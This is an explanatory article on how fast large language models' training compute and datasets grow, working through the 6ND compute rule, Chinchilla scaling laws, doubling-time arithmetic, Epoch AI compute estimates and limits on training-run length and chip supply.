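# How fast large AI models learn: growth in training compute and data, and whether progress is exponential

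## Three meanings of learning speed, and their units

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. To train one, developers feed an enormous body of text to a network of adjustable numbers and run a procedure that adjusts them slightly after each batch to improve the next predictions. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the models have become far more capable over the same period. People often describe this as AI learning faster, but that phrase can refer to at least three different quantities.

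- **Throughput** is how much material a model processes per day of training. Its unit is tokens per day, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.
- **Sample efficiency** is how much a model improves for each token it trains on. One way to express it is the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality of prediction.
- **Capability growth** is how much more capable the best models become per calendar year. The unit depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, has the best models gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the group derives from many benchmarks.

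Throughput can rise while the amount a model learns from each token stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1.4 trillion tokens with 1,000 chips in 20 days, a throughput of 70 billion tokens a day. The developer then repeats the run on 2,000 chips with the same model and the same text in the same batches, splitting each batch across all the chips. If the chips share the work perfectly, the run takes ten days and throughput doubles to 140 billion tokens a day. The finished model is the same apart from rounding errors, so it learned as much from each token as before.

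Sample efficiency can even drop. Developers often keep more chips busy by enlarging the batch, the amount of text the model reads between two adjustments. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a critical batch size that roughly balances saving time against saving compute. A run with a batch far above that size needs fewer adjustments and finishes sooner, but the model learns less per token, so it needs more text in total to reach the same result.

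Capability growth is an even less precise meaning of learning speed. It can speed up because either of the other two did, or because a developer paid for a longer training run.

### Tokens, parameters and stages of training

Software splits text into tokens before the model processes it, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio varies with the software and the text, so a trillion tokens at one company is not quite the same amount of text as a trillion at another.

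A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s (sometimes written "FLOPS"), which is a rate used to measure a chip's speed. Older papers, such as the one by Kaplan and colleagues, measure compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

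Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) roughly distinguishes pretraining, which gives the model knowledge, from the later stages, which let it access that knowledge. "Improvement per token" has its clearest meaning in pretraining. In RL the natural unit is the attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens that the model wrote itself.

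### Loss, worked by hand

Pretraining has a standard measure of quality, the loss. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and average the results. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gave these (invented) probabilities:

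| Token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The last column adds up to 10.127, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.53. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the loss would fall to 2.36. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every token a probability of one.

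Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 12.6. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12.6 equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats the two measures as equivalent and proposes them as a shared yardstick for AI developers.

A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test text and how it was split into tokens. Splitting the same sentence into eight tokens instead of four would spread the same total uncertainty over twice as many steps and halve the average loss. Dividing by the length of the raw text instead can avoid this problem. The sentence has 23 characters, and its total loss of 10.127 nats (units of natural logarithm) equals 14.6 bits, or 0.64 bits per character. The choice of text matters even more. *Training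 Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.337 bits per byte for one model on computer code and 1.111 for the same model on mathematics problems. Losses measured over time are comparable only if the test text stays fixed, as it does in the OpenAI record that Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

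### Compute is about six times parameters times tokens

A short rule links the size of a model and the length of its training to the compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token.

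PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This matches the rule, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.52 × 10²² FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against an operation-by-operation count for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate. The gap was larger for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while their detailed count gives 6.3 × 10²³, a quarter more. An error of that size doesn't affect whether we can tell that compute grew fivefold, but it can matter when a model is close to a legal threshold.

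Two mistakes cause larger errors. The first is leaving repeated data out of D. A model that makes two passes over a trillion tokens has processed two trillion. The second is counting every parameter of a "mixture-of-experts" model in N. Such a model sends each token through only part of the network, so N should include only the parameters used to process each token.

### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls along a power law. With data plentiful, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, whether the model was small or large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the point for data as well as size: each doubling takes only a few percent off the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and put the relationship in the form that has become standard:

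L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no predictor could remove, because text is not fully predictable. For example, many words could reasonably follow "I really like". A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. The five constants (E, A, B, a and b) come from fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

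The two groups disagreed about how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have scaled both equally. Hoffmann's group traced much of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to a model during training. The earlier experiments used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their approach, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on a wide range of tasks.

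The equal split follows from the formula. With compute fixed, D equals C/(6N), so a larger N lowers the first penalty and raises the second. The loss is lowest where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the fitted exponents a and b are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as budgets grow.

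Anyone reusing the law should check which constants they have. Hoffmann and colleagues printed E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that those values fit them badly. The original fitting routine had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data penalty by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The original fit implied an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refit agrees with 20:

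L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### Why each step down costs a multiple

Put Chinchilla's numbers into the refitted law. The size penalty is 0.0815 and the data penalty 0.0752, so the reducible loss is 0.157 and the total 1.974. Now multiply the compute by ten, again and again, splitting each increase equally between parameters and tokens:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
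|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the reducible loss to about two thirds of its previous value. Reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^g, where C is compute and g = ab/(a + b), here about 0.178. Halving it takes 2^(1/g) times the compute, or about 49 times. This factor is the same from any starting point, so each further halving takes about 49 times more compute again.

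This is the compute needed for equal *proportional* falls. Falls of equal absolute size each need a larger multiple of compute than the last. From 0.157, a drop of 0.04 multiplies the compute needed by about 5, a second by a further 10, and a third by a further 61.

The last rows of the table call for some caution. The runs behind the fit stopped at around 16 billion parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Hoffmann formula predicts less accurately the further it extrapolates beyond the compute range of its data. Reducible loss is also calculated by subtracting a fitted E from the measured loss, and E varies between fits. The original unrounded constants give Chinchilla a total loss only 0.05 lower than the refit does, but a reducible loss of 0.227 instead of 0.157. A claim that some method "removed a third of the reducible loss"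 has the same uncertainty.

### Growth curves and doubling times

Growth is linear if a quantity gains the same amount every year, and exponential if it multiplies by the same factor every year. It is faster than exponential if the factor itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. (The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity on a finite date, so any real quantity must leave the curve before then.) S-shaped growth starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off below a ceiling. Here are four invented series that all start at 1:

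| Growth | Years 0 to 4 | On an ordinary vertical axis | On a logarithmic vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 | Straight line | Rises, then flattens |
| Exponential | 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 | Bends upward | Straight line |
| Faster than exponential | 1, 5, 50, 1,000, 40,000 | Bends upward more sharply | Still bends upward |
| S-shaped, ceiling 100 | 1, 4.8, 20, 56, 86 | An S | Straight at first, then flattens |

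A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. This makes the last three series easier to tell apart than on an ordinary axis, where they all begin by bending upward. Neither axis can distinguish the series when there is too little data. After one year the four series are practically identical, and after two the exponential and S-shaped series are at 25 and 20, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* addresses this by fitting several candidate curves, including a hyperbolic one, to capability scores and comparing how well each predicts data not used in the fit.

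For exponential growth, the yearly factor and the doubling time carry the same information:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

At 5 times a year, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists the growth of training compute as a yearly factor, as a doubling time, and as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which is the base-10 logarithm of 5. The yearly factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months, so a doubling every 9 months is a factor of 2.5 a year. Percentages cause the most mistakes. Growth of 49% a year is a factor of 1.49, which doubles a quantity in 1.7 years. Dividing 100 by 49 gives about two years, which is too long because it ignores compounding.

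A power law also makes a straight line, but only when *both* axes are logarithmic, with compute instead of time on the horizontal axis. Even then, only the reducible loss makes a straight line; total loss curves and levels off towards E. People who mix up the two kinds of chart read a scaling law as a forecast of exponential progress. If compute grows fivefold every year and methods stay the same, reducible loss falls by a quarter each year under the refitted law. Total loss therefore improves by less each year even though compute grows exponentially. Starting from Chinchilla, it falls by 0.039 in the first year, 0.029 in the second and 0.022 in the third. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has been falling at an increasing rate since early 2026. For that to happen, either compute must grow faster than exponentially or the methods and data must improve.

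## Estimating how fast training compute grows

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so the figure of fivefold growth a year is based on outsiders' estimates for individual models.

### Two estimates for one model

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the group's database of AI models, sets out two main methods. One is to count operations with the rule from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

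compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the FLOP/s on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run reaches, typically 30–50% for large runs. The rest is lost partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, for anyone to estimate its training compute by both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, at a utilisation of 38–43%.

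- **Counting operations:** 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **From the hardware:** 30.84 million hours is 1.11 × 10¹¹ seconds. The H100's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At 40% utilisation, the product is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware estimate is 16% higher. The two would agree if utilisation had averaged 34.5% over all the chip-hours. That is plausible, since chip-hours can include restarts and other time that added nothing to the model. Without Meta's utilisation figure, using the typical range would give anything from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the inputs.

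The most common large mistake with the hardware method is picking the wrong peak speed. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and Nvidia also advertises a doubled figure that applies only when half of certain numbers are zero. For MedBERT, a small medical model whose developers didn't report the format, Epoch AI estimates the resulting ambiguity at a factor of four.

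When a developer discloses neither the training tokens nor the chips used, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. These estimates can't be used to study how compute affects test scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

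Epoch AI grades its estimates by the width of their 90% intervals. A "confident" estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 31. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it is graded speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. These margins are wide for a single model, but on a trend of fivefold growth a year, a factor of 3 is only about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 is about two years.

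### Fitting the trend

Researchers estimate the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of frontier models' training compute against release date. Ten raised to the power of the slope is the yearly growth factor. For its current figure, Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it was released. It estimates that these models' training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

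Epoch AI usually calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws models at random from the list, allowing repeats, refits the line, and does this hundreds of times. The interval shows how much the slope depends on which models are in the list. It doesn't account for errors caused by a bad definition of "frontier" or by models missing from the list.

A fit to five well-known models shows the procedure, and also how easily the answer moves:

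| Model | Release | Years after January 2020 | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.41 | 3 × 10²³ | 23.48 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.20 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25.30 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 3.93 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4.56 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.58 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.52 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 |

The slope is 0.594, which means compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year, not 5. Five points are too few for a reliable estimate, and the result also depends on which models are included. GPT-3 was the largest language model of its time, so it raises the start of the line and flattens the slope. A top-five rule also includes GPT-3's smaller contemporaries, which lowers the starting point.

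Epoch AI tested many such choices on data up to May 2024. It calls a model "notable" if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognised test, is historically important or has many users.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models | February 2022 to 2024 | 4.4 | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
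| Ten largest at release, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models at release | Mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The figure of 9.5 is an outlier because language models began far below the largest AI systems of other kinds and caught up around 2020, so a fit that starts in 2017 mixes this catch-up with the growth of the frontier. The estimate in the second row is very uncertain because it covers barely two years of data, and its interval runs from 1.5 to almost 12. Epoch AI's own summary in 2024 was 4 to 5 times a year. Over five years, growth of 4 times a year gives a 1,000-fold increase, while 5 times a year gives 3,100-fold.

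Epoch AI tested whether training compute grows exponentially by comparing a single exponential with a hyperbolic curve and with exponentials that change rate or jump at some date. For the ten largest models, an exponential that slowed around 2018 beat the single exponential in every bootstrap sample, and the hyperbolic curve never did. For all notable models, no alternative was reliably better than the single exponential, though Epoch AI couldn't rule out an acceleration.

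Predicting the compute of later models tests a growth rate more strictly than fitting it to past ones. Starting from GPT-3, Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4 to 5 times a year would put the largest model at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ when Gemini Ultra did. The estimates for both models in the table above fall within these ranges. Extending the same calculation to Grok 4 gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 times a year and 1.1 × 10²⁷ at 5 times a year. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ is closer to the lower figure.

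### The 3.4-month doubling of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known earlier estimate, found much faster growth. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Compute increased 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go.

Growth in the largest training runs nearly stopped soon after OpenAI published its estimate that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* finds less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend would have produced about ten. AlphaGo Zero held the record for training compute for nearly four years, and GPT-3, released two and a half years after it, used about the same amount. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,700 times,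 whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have increased it about 170 million times.

AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master were unrepresentative of other training runs because DeepMind used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. They make the compute trend look very steep when they fall at the end of the series and flatter when they fall near the start. For example, adding them back to Epoch AI's fit for the ten largest models lowers the growth rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. A useful check on any compute trend is to refit it without the one or two largest runs. If the slope changes a lot, it reflects those runs more than the field as a whole.

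### Models and stages missing from the data

A top-five list can only rank models whose training compute someone has been able to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that 44 of 70 notable base models in 2023 had a compute figure. Missing small models hardly affects a frontier trend, but missing large, recent ones makes the fitted slope too low. This problem is growing because Epoch AI has had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4, which is now well over a year old.

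Outsiders can only guess at the training compute of newer models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a probable example. Adding that guess to the five-model fit, dated mid-2026, leaves growth at about 4 times a year. If the guess is right, it gives no sign that undisclosed training runs are above the known trend.

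Estimates can also miss growth in reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI's main compute figure covers pretraining, and a separate column records compute for later phases that start from a pretrained model, which normally include RL. Suppose pretraining compute grows 25-fold in two years, or 5 times a year. If RL compute was negligible at the start and equals pretraining compute at the end, the total has grown 50-fold, or about 7.1 times a year. A developer that moves chips from pretraining to RL will seem to have slowed down even if its total compute is still growing.

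Even the full compute total for a released model leaves out the experiments that preceded it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a lot of compute to find out which training methods work before they commit to a long run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such work rather than to final training runs. A developer's total compute can therefore grow quickly even if the compute used in its largest run does not.

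### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

In the hardware formula, training compute can grow through more chips, faster chips, longer runs or better utilisation. Epoch AI measured the first three separately for models since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest when released. Two other sources cover only the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers the leading systems, and *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast, compares three generations of training system, from GPT-4's roughly 24,000 chips in 2022 to a site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 in 2026.

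| Growth per year | Epoch AI, since 2018 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | *Slowdown After 2028*, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | – | – |
| Together | 3.65 | 2.5 | 3.55 |

Utilisation adds little. Epoch AI found growth of about 1.1 times a year, from only 22 models.

Run length has grown more slowly in recent years. For models among the top five since 2020, Epoch AI finds 1.4 times a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). It also writes that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute. The two figures look as though they belong together, but they don't. Because the parts multiply, their shares come from logarithms:

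ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.336 / 1.609 = 21%

For growth since 2020, a fifth is the better figure for the share of compute growth that comes from longer training runs. The older breakdown in the table gives a third (ln 1.53 / ln 3.65 = 33%) because both of its inputs differ. Replacing its total of 3.65 with the faster total of 5 lowers the share to 26%, and also using the newer run-length figure lowers it to 21%. The 3.65 is itself low because many models lack one of the three measurements. A direct fit to the same group's compute gives 4.17.

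The choice affects forecasts. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would slow from 5 times a year to 5/1.4, or 3.6, times a year. Removing a third of the growth instead would give a forecast of 2.9. The 3.6 is also close to the 3.55 in the table's last column, which *Slowdown After 2028* derives from chip counts and speeds alone.

### Why runs beyond about nine months stop paying

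Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and the reason is economic. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who must finish a model by a deadline T and can choose the starting date S. Starting early leaves more time to train. Starting late means better chips for the same money. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total by the deadline is proportional to

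e^(gS) × (T − S)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g. The best length therefore depends only on g, the rate at which things improve while the developer waits. Better training methods also count towards g if the developer has to choose a method at the start.

Epoch AI's later update takes hardware that improves 1.35 times a year per dollar and algorithms that improve 3 times a year. A continuous rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor, so g = 0.300 + 1.099 = 1.399, and 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. With those inputs, runs of other lengths that end on the same day compare as follows:

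| Run length | Effective compute, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

An 18-month run uses its chips for twice as long as a 9-month run but still ends up behind, because its chips and methods are older. Extra length stops helping at about nine months, but a year-long run loses only 6%, and the serious losses come with longer runs.

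The limit also depends on the assumptions. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of software progress range from 2x to 6x a year. With older inputs, Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years from hardware progress alone and 6.5 months once they added better software and growing budgets. In a case they added in May 2026, the developer can install new chips during the run, and the limit becomes 10.2 months.

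*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested whether developers choose run lengths this way, using data on 95 runs, and concluded that they don't. The average run used a chip that was two and a half years old, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. Runs in the same year showed no trade-off between length and hardware quality, except in a year with only four data points. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often gains nothing. However, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within all but the tightest of the limits. A commenter from Epoch AI replied that developers mainly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of releasing late, but still expected a limit of around a year to hold. The formula therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to the maximum practical length of a run, even though it describes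 developers' decisions poorly.

If Epoch AI's trends continue, training runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating from Llama 3.1 405B gives a slightly later date. Meta trained it for 30.84 million chip-hours on about 16,000 chips, which works out to roughly 80 days. If run length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year from mid-2024, it reaches 8.6 months in early 2028.

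### Whether fivefold growth can last

Once training runs stop getting longer, all further growth in training compute has to come from the hardware. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence in Epoch AI's data isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip. The total computing power of the world's installed AI chips tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in that total will slow towards the same rate.

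For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the largest run must use a rising share of the world's chips. While runs lengthen by 1.4 times a year, the computing power of the chips used in the largest run has to grow by 5/1.4, or 3.6 times a year. The total computing power of the world's chips grows by 2.5 times a year, so the largest run's share has to grow by 3.6/2.5, or 1.4 times a year. Once runs stop getting longer, the share has to grow by 5/2.5, or double every year.

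There are still enough chips for larger training runs. At 40% utilisation, a run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 120,000 H100s for four months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so such a run would need less than 1% of them. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million and used roughly half for research and development. The run would have taken about a seventh of that half, and doubling that share every year would use up the rest in three years.

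Developers can also increase their compute by gaining a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide under Epoch AI's assumption about installation time, or about half if installation takes longer and only 12 million were running. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it each year. If the world total triples each year, they hold about 80% of it within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold each year, they reach that share in three years.

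Spending sets a similar limit. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5 times a year. This is consistent with fivefold growth in compute, since 5/3.5 is 1.43, close to the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. Spending has kept pace so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. But the largest cloud companies, which build most of the data centres, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, the yearly growth rate of chip sales measured in computing power. Fivefold growth in those sales would require spending on chips to grow about 3.4-fold every year, and total capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI argues that even fourfold growth would require that total to more than double annually,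 which is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and at fivefold annual growth the largest training run becomes 25 times larger in that time. Developers and investors therefore have to commit to the next generation long before they know whether the previous one has paid off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that long lead times alone will slow growth, because each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the wait between starting a project and selling its product.

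By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027 and a return to trend after that, according to its posts copied in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Until then, a developer that needs more compute for a training run than its largest site can provide must spread the run over several sites.

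On its trends dashboard, Epoch AI nevertheless expects training compute to keep growing through 2030. The group's median projection from 2025 was for 4.6-fold growth a year until then, with a single training cluster worth $200 billion by the end of the period. Epoch AI's own calculations of chip supply make that projection hard to believe without a large further rise in investment. Growth near the current rate looks possible for another two or three years, while developers can still draw on chips that now do other work. If training runs stopped getting longer and the largest run's share of the world's chips stopped rising, training compute would grow only as fast as the supply of chips, doubling every 9 months instead of every 5.2. Under the refitted scaling law, with methods unchanged, reducible loss would then fall by about 15% a year instead of 25%.

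## Estimating how much data models are trained on, and how fast they process it

Training compute (C) is roughly 6 times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so developers can use extra compute to train a larger model, to train on more tokens, or both. Token counts are often easier to check than compute, because developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) usually publish how many tokens they used.

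### Unique tokens and processed tokens

"Dataset size" can count each training example once, or it can count every token the model processes, including repeats. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* uses the first measure, and D in the compute rule is the second. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, Epoch AI lists a dataset size of 11 billion and training compute of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the compute by 6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ gives 211 billion processed tokens, so the model made about 19 passes over its data.

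Developers can also train a model on less data than they prepared. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US start-up Arcee AI prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens for a model and used 17 trillion of them.

Confusing words with tokens causes smaller errors. Our World in Data measures language data in words in one place and in tokens in another. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a token of English is about 0.8 words, so confusing the two changes a count by about a quarter. If GPT-2's 11 billion are words rather than tokens, the number of passes drops from 19 to 15. The way the tokeniser splits text matters about as much. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a tokeniser that lets some tokens span several words. The model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other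 tokenisers the paper compares.

Epoch AI lists a dataset of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025. That is four times the next largest dataset in its list. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) has no token count for this model, only 2.1 million chip-hours and about 5 billion active parameters (those that process any one token). Dividing Epoch AI's compute estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6 × 5 × 10⁹ gives about 160 trillion tokens, so the listed figure seems to have been calculated from compute. If so, it measures tokens processed in training, and any error in the compute estimate carries over to it. I would leave it out of any trend in dataset size.

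### Growth in dataset size

Epoch AI finds that the datasets used to train language models have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year. In a paper revised in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0, from about 80 language models published since 2010. Over three years, datasets would grow about 51-fold at the higher rate and 14-fold at the lower one.

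Token counts published since 2024 fit neither rate. The table below starts from Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, and compares later models' token counts with those that growth of 3.7 times a year would have produced. The figures for Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 come from Epoch AI's list. The others come from four developers' reports: Sirovatka and colleagues' on Trinity Large, *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

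| Model | Published | Trillions of tokens | At 3.7 times a year from Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 58 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 75 |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 | 160 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 250 |
| K2-Horizon (32B) | November 2026 | 22 | 440 |

None of the later models in the table exceeds Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. Other recent models used less. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8.2 trillion, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a target of about 20 trillion for its first corpus, with Llama 3's 15 trillion as the reference point. Differences between tokenisers are far too small to explain a gap of ten times or more.

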